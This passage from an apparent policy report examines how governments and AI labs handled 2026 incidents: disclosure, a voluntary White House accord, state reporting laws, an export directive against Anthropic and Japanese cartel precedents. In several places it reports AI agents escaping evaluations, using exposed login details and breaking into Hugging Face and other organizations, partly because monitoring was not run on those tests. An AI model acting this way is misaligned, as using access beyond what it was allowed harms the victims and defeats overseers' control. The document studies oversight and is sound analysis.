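The first announcement left out those sightings. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed login details to enter accounts on four other services. The full report came out on 26 August, and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, described several warning signs that the company had missed or failed to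 act on.

OpenAI said it had informed Hugging Face and the maker of the software its agents had exploited, and that it was contacting the owners of the other services. It did not mention a report to a government agency in these statements, although it may have made one privately. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

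### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had apparently been unaware of these cases for up to three months, then made them public within nine days of OpenAI's announcement. It had reached two of the organizations and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about them.

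Meta disclosed a similar incident the following week. Google's models had broken into three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

There is no sign that a government request prompted the July disclosures. The White House invited labs to a meeting a few days later, but *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Rozen, 2026) describes the subject as voluntary tests of hacking ability. A government played a part in a later case. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke by phone with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a public portal for health statistics on 18 June. Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

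The labs seem to have influenced each other more than officials influenced them. Disclosure may become easier as more firms do it, unlike restraint in the steel cartel, because a lab that admits to a break-in after two competitors have done so attracts less blame than the first. This would help explain why the announcements came so close together. It also makes them weak evidence of how a lab would handle an embarrassing incident that no competitor shared.

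The labs' accounts may also be incomplete. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise. On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. It is unclear whether OpenAI already knew about that attempt.

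### What a useful report contains

The victim needs a report first, because it has to know which of its systems the agents entered and whether they could still be there. The maker of any faulty software needs enough detail to repair it. Neither has much use for an explanation of why the model misbehaved.

A government agency does need that explanation, because it has to judge whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. It would want to know which model was involved, whether the public can use it, what task it was attempting and which safeguards were off. These details can change what an incident implies about the risk elsewhere. OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards, and the company later found that its model could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure under ChatGPT's normal settings.

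The report should also give the date when anyone at the lab first saw a sign of trouble, which may be much earlier than the date when managers understood it. The late May sightings make the Hugging Face breach look more like a failure to pass on a warning than a sudden failure that the company caught within ten days.

Other labs also need to hear about incidents quickly. Irregular, a security firm, ran the tests in which models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other companies. It said Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If someone had noticed and reported the first case in April, Irregular's other clients could have checked their own tests months sooner. A government office could pass on such a warning without naming the lab, which might make the lab more willing to report.

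No lab can supply all this at once. A sensible agency would therefore ask for a short notice within days and a full account later, with a public version that omits instructions for any attack that still works.

### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a two-page document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign.

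Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company agreed to establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
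2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

All of these reports go to the company's own board. The four points include no request that a company tell the government, the victim or the public about an incident, even though the summer's break-ins were a major reason for the meeting. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and they could exchange reports at those meetings.

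CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The commitment contains no penalties. Trump told reporters that the companies should police themselves and that the models were too complex for outsiders to inspect easily. Japan's nuclear regulators depended on the utilities for much the same reason.

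The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The prospect of a law would normally give the companies a reason to comply, since a visible failure would strengthen the case for one. But Trump opposes federal AI legislation, so the threat is not very credible while he is in office. The companies have more to fear from bad publicity, because their leaders signed in public.

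The commitment is also vague compared with the pollution agreements in Japanese cities. Yokohama's agreement specified the sulphur content of the coal, which an inspector could test. The six companies promised controls that work but did not say how anyone would measure whether they do.

The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting by the January deadline to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model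 safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The dates are still an improvement. Before 1 January, no one could have said that a company was late. From then on, a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy.

### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the audit

Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay for it. Listed companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, but the law restricts who may audit them, a regulator inspects the auditors' work, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. AI auditors work under none of these constraints, and one that expects to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

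The lack of an outside standard may matter more. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company did not write. Under the December timetable, the AI auditors will apparently start from the companies' own internal standards, which are due a month after the auditors are hired. A company could ask its auditor to help draft those standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

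Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and notes that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and some of her remedies, such as accreditation and minimum qualifications, would bring business to firms like hers. Her description of the gap is accurate, but her commercial interest is a reason to doubt that established audit firms are the right ones to fill it, especially since few of them have much experience of how frontier models behave.

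People with that experience often already work with the labs. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, the firm that had been running the tests. Irregular knew the tests well, but it had its own reputation to protect.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved. OpenAI chose the organizations and controlled what they could see, but they published their own report, so outsiders could read and criticize it. In that respect the arrangement was better than the accord, which guarantees only that the board committee will read an audit.

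Rivals could also audit each other. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A rival has the expertise and little reason to be lenient, unless the two labs agree to go easy on each other. But a test of public models would not have revealed the Hugging Face problem, which mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

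An honest auditor can still miss a problem if the audit's scope is too narrow. OpenAI had software that monitored its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on the evaluations that led to the breach. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. An auditor who only checked that the monitoring worked where OpenAI had installed it could have given a favourable report in June. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to ask which activities were not monitored.

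### What the states require

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

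California's AI safety law did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Three of its four categories of critical incident require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks leaving out such a breach was a mistake.

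Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California in August to strengthen it. OpenAI may have learned from the incident. It also had a commercial reason, because it had already suffered the consequences of disclosure and a stricter law would make its competitors disclose too.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. By the earlier reasoning, a lab that puts its chance of being caught at one in ten would expect to lose at most $100,000 in fines by staying silent, which is probably far less than a class action would cost it. Labs may still comply, because executives who would ignore a request are often unwilling to break a law, and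 their lawyers will advise against it.

A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July. OpenAI went public about a day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic took at most nine days from the start of its search. The date the reporting period starts matters more than its length. If it had started with the sightings in late May, even California's 15 days would have run out by mid-June, about a month before the break-in. If it starts only when managers understand what has happened, a lab with poor internal communication gets more time than a well-run one.

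Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. The voluntary audits will therefore probably begin about a year before the compulsory ones. The early start could give auditors practice, but companies could also get used to narrow, private reports and then present them to Illinois as standard practice.

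### What a voluntary channel adds

A request can cover incidents that a statute omits. No legislature had foreseen the Hugging Face breach precisely enough to define it, but an official could have asked labs to report any case in which a model reached a system it was not supposed to. The same request could cover near misses, such as the sightings in May, which are useful warnings but rarely meet a legal definition of harm. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how California is putting SB 53 into practice. A year of voluntary reports would help California and other states write better definitions.

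Federal agencies may also be able to do more with incident reports than state agencies can. An intelligence agency can compare a lab's report with classified information about attacks elsewhere and warn operators across the country. A state emergency office can do much less of this.

But labs need a reason to use the channel. One model is American aviation, where pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. This protection lowers C in the inequality instead of raising R. Serious accidents still fall under a separate legal duty to report. The Joint Commitment offers labs no comparable protection, and a federal office could not easily promise it because the office can't stop a victim from suing.

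One risk of confidentiality is that only officials would know whether they had responded to the reports, and the White House may prefer not to publicize the failures of American labs. Regular public summaries that give the number and type of incidents, but no names, would reduce this risk.

A voluntary channel would matter most if the state laws disappeared. Congress has tried to override state rules on AI, and if it succeeded without creating a federal duty to report, officials could only ask labs to report incidents. They would then depend heavily on employees to reveal what a lab had withheld. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation by their employer. Employees would also want to know that officials will not give their names to the company, as officials did in the TEPCO case.

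## Asking a lab to hold back a model

Testing and incident reports take up staff time and may embarrass a lab, but a lab that holds back a finished model loses revenue every day. In June 2026 the US government got two labs to hold back models within a two-week period. It used export control law to order Anthropic to restrict two models, and it asked OpenAI to offer a new model only to approved customers at first. Only the request to OpenAI was administrative guidance, but OpenAI received it while the best models of Anthropic, its closest rival, were offline because of the order.

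### The export directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that used it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

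Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed letter" from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these private letters to tell a company that it now needs an export licence for a stated activity. Anthropic would need a licence before it gave access to either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times (2026).

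The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

Anthropic also objected in public that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It considered the flaws minor and said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every lab would essentially stop new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

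Talks continued almost daily. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The next day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). His letter also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees but did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

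By then Anthropic had made several concessions. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded a further commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government had therefore used a power over foreign access to obtain promises about testing, which the president's order of 2 June had left voluntary.

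### The government's reasons and its legal authority

The letter of 12 June gave one general reason, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but did not explain what had prompted the order. Officials told Anthropic about the bypass separately. Semafor also reported that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

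These concerns are compatible, but a bypass calls for a better classifier, while doubtful customers call for a list of approved partners. The government got both remedies before it lifted the order, so it is unclear from the settlement which concern mattered more.

Anthropic later tested how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The government does not seem to have published the assessment it relied on, so outsiders have only Anthropic's side of the technical argument.

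Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the procedure at a House hearing reported by S&P Global (2026) in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and that there had been no interagency review because the law did not require one. He would not confirm a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI, the department's testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments.

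That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is true, the models were not much safer on 30 June than on 12 June, apart from one narrow fix.

A wider review might also have exposed problems with the legal basis. Commerce has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential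 to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

Both grounds assume that an export takes place, but Fable 5 stays on the company's servers and users send it requests over the internet. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) treats this as the central difficulty, because only access to the model's abilities crosses a border. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers soon sued to overturn the directive, but the models were available again before the end of the month.

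### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic was still negotiating. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

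Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees about the request on Wednesday 24 June. He said the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The same day, he discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, while ordinary ChatGPT users had to wait. According to Quartz (2026), there were 20 partners, and OpenAI gave the government their names. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI said it had agreed because this seemed the "strongest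 path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved a wide launch. GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the word "approval" and said that "no such permission is required or granted".

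The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI would hardly have let officials choose its customers one by one if it had felt free to ignore them. Neither side published what the tests had to show before the public could use the model, so the conditions for ending the restriction were as unclear as those for restarting the Hamaoka nuclear plant.

### Whether the directive made the request effective

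OpenAI complied two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. It may have done so because it saw what happened to Anthropic, but the timing alone does not prove this.

There is some evidence for it. The directive would have raised p, the probability of retaliation in the compliance condition drawn from the Japanese disputes, because before 12 June a lab might reasonably have thought that no agency could or would shut down a popular product overnight. Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, also spoke to Altman directly about GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

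In July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". His answer shows that a senior official saw the directive as a source of leverage, but not that OpenAI was thinking about the directive in June.

The government was apparently not asking for something OpenAI would have done anyway. According to a Politico report relayed by PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*, the company had not planned to restrict access until the White House asked. Still, it had several reasons to agree that had nothing to do with Anthropic:

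- It had been working with officials on the release since before 12 June, according to Axios's source.
- The source also said that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Anthropic had chosen to restrict an earlier Mythos model in April, so a staged release was already familiar practice for models this good at hacking.
- The president's order of 2 June had asked officials to design a voluntary review, and a cooperative lab could hope to influence it.
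- If criminals had used GPT-5.6 in a serious attack just after OpenAI had ignored a government warning, the company would have taken much of the blame.

The delay was also short. Altman had told staff he hoped for a wide release a couple of weeks after the preview, and the release came at about that time. Since the firm got roughly the terms it wanted, the delay is weak evidence that it acted out of fear.

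OpenAI may even have thought that the June directive had little bearing on its own position. The government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If OpenAI saw the directive as part of that quarrel, it would have expected to be treated more gently.

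The directive probably made a flat refusal look much more dangerous, but OpenAI might well have accepted a 13-day delay without it. Records of when officials first raised the idea would help settle the question. If OpenAI resisted until 12 June and then agreed, there would be a strong case that the directive intimidated it. If it had already agreed in principle, the directive cannot have mattered much. A request for a delay of several months would better test the government's leverage, because OpenAI would be less likely to agree out of goodwill alone.

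### What the government could use against a lab

Export licensing is the government's fastest way to hold back a model. One department can act by private letter without consulting the others, and the letter of 26 June reserved the right to change the licence requirements again "should circumstances change", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. But the June order also harmed the government's own interests. It took a tool away from allied governments and the people who defend American networks, and European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington. It also withdrew a leading American product from the world market, which the administration wants American AI to dominate.

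Because the legal basis is weak, the government also risks losing this power over every lab if one sues and wins. Commerce can therefore credibly threaten to suspend one model for a few weeks, but a threat to keep it off the market for a year would be less credible, because the lab would have much more reason to sue and the allies more reason to complain.

The government can also stop buying from a lab, or discourage its own suppliers from doing so. The blacklisting of Anthropic shows that this threat is real, but carrying it out leaves officials with less to threaten. Cutting off a lab may also deprive agencies of a tool they want. Some agencies were among the first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 in June, only months after the blacklisting. If holding back a model were costly enough, a lab that earns most of its money from private customers could accept losing federal contracts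 instead.

Withholding permits for data centres and power supplies would put more direct pressure on training, because a lab can't train a larger model without somewhere to run the chips. There is no sign that federal officials have threatened a lab with this. State and local authorities issue many of the permits, and the effect would take months to reach a lab that already has enough computing power. Blocking construction would also contradict the administration's aim of staying ahead of China, so this is probably the least credible threat it could make.

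Officials can easily issue a public warning. Saying that a model is dangerous could frighten customers and investors, and Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public in June. But a lab can respond publicly too, as Anthropic did when it published its objections within hours. Dozens of security experts supported it two days later. Officials would be more persuasive if they released their evidence, but it may be secret. They would also have to explain why the public should worry about one company's model when the president was dismissing warnings about AI in general.

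Together, these levers can delay a release for a few weeks, but none is well suited to making a lab train more slowly.

### Requests to slow down training

Both June measures were examples of release restraint, since they limited access to models the labs had already built. OpenAI could still use GPT-5.6 internally and keep training its successors. Anthropic could do the same with its own models, except that its foreign employees lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for two weeks.

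Holding back a model's release does nothing about dangers that arise inside a lab. Officials could have delayed GPT-5.6 for a year without preventing the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

No government appears to have publicly asked a particular lab to slow its training. The nearest thing is the Seoul pledge of 2024, but it did not call on companies to slow down before they reached the limits they had set for themselves. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 calls for monitoring during training but does not restrict its speed. Officials may have made private requests that outsiders could not easily learn about.

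Trump has openly opposed a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk also asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Garekar attributes his position mainly to the contest with China (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

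In the Japanese steel dispute, the producers wanted production cuts and the ministry backed them, although Sumitomo Metals rebelled. The usual roles were reversed in 2026, when the heads of several leading labs asked for restraint and the president refused to support it. An official who privately urged a lab to train more slowly would have little leverage, because the lab could appeal to the White House and expect to win.

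### The training delay that Anthropic announced itself

Anthropic then slowed down on its own, without any public request from the government. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that labs need to move more slowly.

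Amodei wanted to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from teams that make models more capable. The reassignment is better evidence of a real sacrifice than the delay alone, since outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

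Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a full pause, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it did not go far enough (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

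A six-week delay can set Anthropic back a good deal against its rivals and still give the rest of the world very little extra time. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on day 100 and its nearest rival on day 110. If Anthropic waits 42 days, it reaches the capability on day 142, but the rival still reaches it on day 110. The world gains ten days, and Anthropic goes from ten days ahead to 32 days behind.

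In general, the delay gains the world time only if Anthropic is ahead, and the gain is the length of the delay or of Anthropic's lead, whichever is shorter. Nobody knows in advance who will be first, so the delay may gain no time. It is also only a partial stop, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that may help the next model catch up.

This calculation leaves out the benefit that Amodei emphasized. Six weeks of work on security could prevent someone from stealing the model, and better alignment could make it less likely to cause harm, even if dangerous capabilities arrive elsewhere on almost the same date. The delay might also persuade competitors to do something similar. Amodei has long argued that labs copy safety practices when those practices help a rival attract staff and customers. This is more plausible for a safeguard that competitors can adopt easily than for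 six weeks of lost training.

In an earlier case, OpenAI slowed down for a different reason. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A lab that has just lost control of its agents has an immediate interest in stopping to repair the fault, so this pause is little evidence of whether it would wait for the public's benefit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" by every leading lab.

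### What rivals can undo

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation the company wants. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to keep training, but the calculation above supports it. The argument also suggests why a government request to a single lab would achieve little, even if the lab complied fully.

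A request to all the leading American labs would gain more time than a request to one. The gain would depend on how far the United States was ahead of other countries. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American lab held back for a year, the world might gain at most about six to twelve months before a Chinese lab reached the same point. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, so he considers an agreement with China necessary. Even if he is right, a few months would be worth much more than a few days, because governments could use them to negotiate.

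American requests have little influence on foreign labs. An American official can call OpenAI and mention federal contracts or export licences, but a Chinese developer receives few benefits from the American government that it could lose, and it has to satisfy its own government. The Chinese government might also see slower American progress as a chance to catch up.

Open-weight models weaken requests to hold back a model in particular, because officials cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 did in Amazon's report and reproduce the same attack. By that account, the June directive took Fable 5 away from its users but left the ability that had alarmed officials available to anyone.

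The directive may still have kept attackers from gaining more advanced abilities. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so a bypass that exposed those skills would have given attackers new abilities. For a few days at the end of June, neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 was open to the public, so users could not switch from one to the other. Holding back a release is therefore most useful when the model is much more capable than any that people can download, and when officials treat the few comparable models alike.

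Holding back a model also becomes less useful as other labs catch up. A two-week delay may give defenders enough time to fix the most serious flaws that the model finds in important systems, but a longer one helps them little once a rival offers the same abilities. Slowing down training could give defenders more time if the other leading labs slowed down too. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic said a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

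## When firms restrain themselves together: competition law

A lab that slows down alone, as Anthropic did in November 2026, may lose customers to rivals that carry on, but it loses far fewer if they all slow down together. However, competitors who agree to limit output or delay products may be forming an illegal cartel, even if officials encouraged them. The steel presidents of 1965 assumed that MITI's endorsement would protect them. Japanese oil companies made a similar assumption and were criminally prosecuted.

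### The oil cartel prosecutions

After the Occupation ended in 1952, opposition to Japan's Antimonopoly Act became open. As *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* recounts, the Diet weakened the Act in 1953 and passed special statutes to bypass it, and ministries used administrative guidance to protect other cartels. The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC), which enforces the Act, had little success against arrangements that MITI supported.

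In the oil industry, MITI gave guidance on both production and prices. After it dropped its production limits in 1966, the refiners' trade association continued to divide crude oil processing among its members, and officials knew it. When crude oil prices rose from 1971, MITI asked the companies to absorb part of the increase and to get its consent before raising their own prices.

Between late 1972 and November 1973, twelve oil companies agreed on several rounds of price increases. Most of these came before October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies and the price of crude began a rise of about fourfold. Japanese consumers faced shortages and soaring prices that winter, and many blamed the oil companies. In February 1974 the JFTC asked prosecutors to bring criminal charges, which it had hardly ever done before. In May prosecutors indicted the trade association and its officers over production,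 and the twelve companies and fourteen of their executives over prices.

The Tokyo High Court decided the two cases on the same day in September 1980, with opposite results. In the production case, the judges found that the association had illegally restricted competition but acquitted the defendants because they had good reason to believe their conduct was lawful. MITI had known of the allocations and treated them as a way of carrying out its own policy.

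This acquittal was of limited use to other firms because the court excused the defendants' mistake about the law without approving the allocations. Once the judgment was public, another trade association could hardly claim the same mistake.

In the price case, the High Court convicted the defendants. MITI had tried to limit price increases but had not asked the companies to raise prices together. The court fined each company no more than 2.5 million yen and gave the executives suspended prison sentences.

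### What the Supreme Court decided in 1984

The Supreme Court largely upheld the convictions in February 1984 but accepted that guidance can sometimes excuse a cartel.

No statute directly authorized MITI's requests, so the Court first asked when guidance on prices is lawful. It held that such guidance is lawful if circumstances make it necessary, officials use methods that society would consider reasonable, and the guidance does not substantially conflict with the ultimate purpose of the Antimonopoly Act. That purpose is to protect consumers and the healthy development of the economy.

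The Court then held that an agreement between firms that appears to violate the Act is not unlawful if the firms made it to follow lawful guidance. Firms therefore lose this excuse if they agree on anything beyond what officials asked for.

The oil companies could perhaps have lawfully agreed on the maximum increase that the industry would propose to MITI. But they also agreed that once the ministry consented, they would all raise prices by the full amount it allowed, starting on a set date. MITI's guidance set only a ceiling, so any company could have charged less, but their agreement turned that ceiling into a common price.

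The Court did not say how closely an agreement must match the guidance, and later cases have done little to clarify this. A cautious company would therefore keep this defense for trial and not rely on it when planning.

Consumers who sued the oil companies had little success. Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that courts in two cases found that the companies had formed a cartel but refused to award damages, because OPEC might have caused the price increases. In one case, 98 members of a housewives' federation appealed. In another, 343 Tokyo consumers settled after the companies agreed to pay part of their legal fees and donate money to legal assistance. The Supreme Court rejected the remaining claims in 1987 and 1989 because the consumers had not proved that they would have paid less without the cartel.

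### The 1994 guidelines for officials

The oil judgments also embarrassed the ministries, because officials had encouraged conduct that turned out to be criminal. The JFTC published its views on guidance in 1981 and replaced them in June 1994 with its *Guidelines Concerning Administrative Guidance under the Antimonopoly Act*. Their basic principle is that the Act applies to firms even when guidance led them to break it.

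The JFTC has fewer concerns when a statute specifically provides for the guidance and each firm decides for itself whether to comply. It regards other requests as risky if they affect the main ways in which firms compete:

- **Prices.** Officials may encourage a cartel if they suggest a figure for a price increase or ask firms not to offer discounts.
- **Quantities.** Targets for output, imports or investment can have the same effect, as can sharing each firm's plans with its competitors.
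- **Entry.** Officials should not ask a newcomer to get the consent of existing firms, because those firms can then keep it out.

If officials send a request through a trade association, as MITI often did, the members will probably discuss how to respond and may divide the burden among themselves. The JFTC prefers officials to approach firms individually and to consult it beforehand.

Under these guidelines, asking each lab to submit its models for testing would be fairly safe, because the request would not tell labs what to charge or how much to produce. Asking labs to limit the computing power they use for training would be much riskier, since the limit would resemble a target for output or investment. Cartel penalties are also heavier than in 1980. An individual can now go to prison for up to five years, according to Global Legal Insights' *Japan* (2026).

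### Why official encouragement gives no immunity in America

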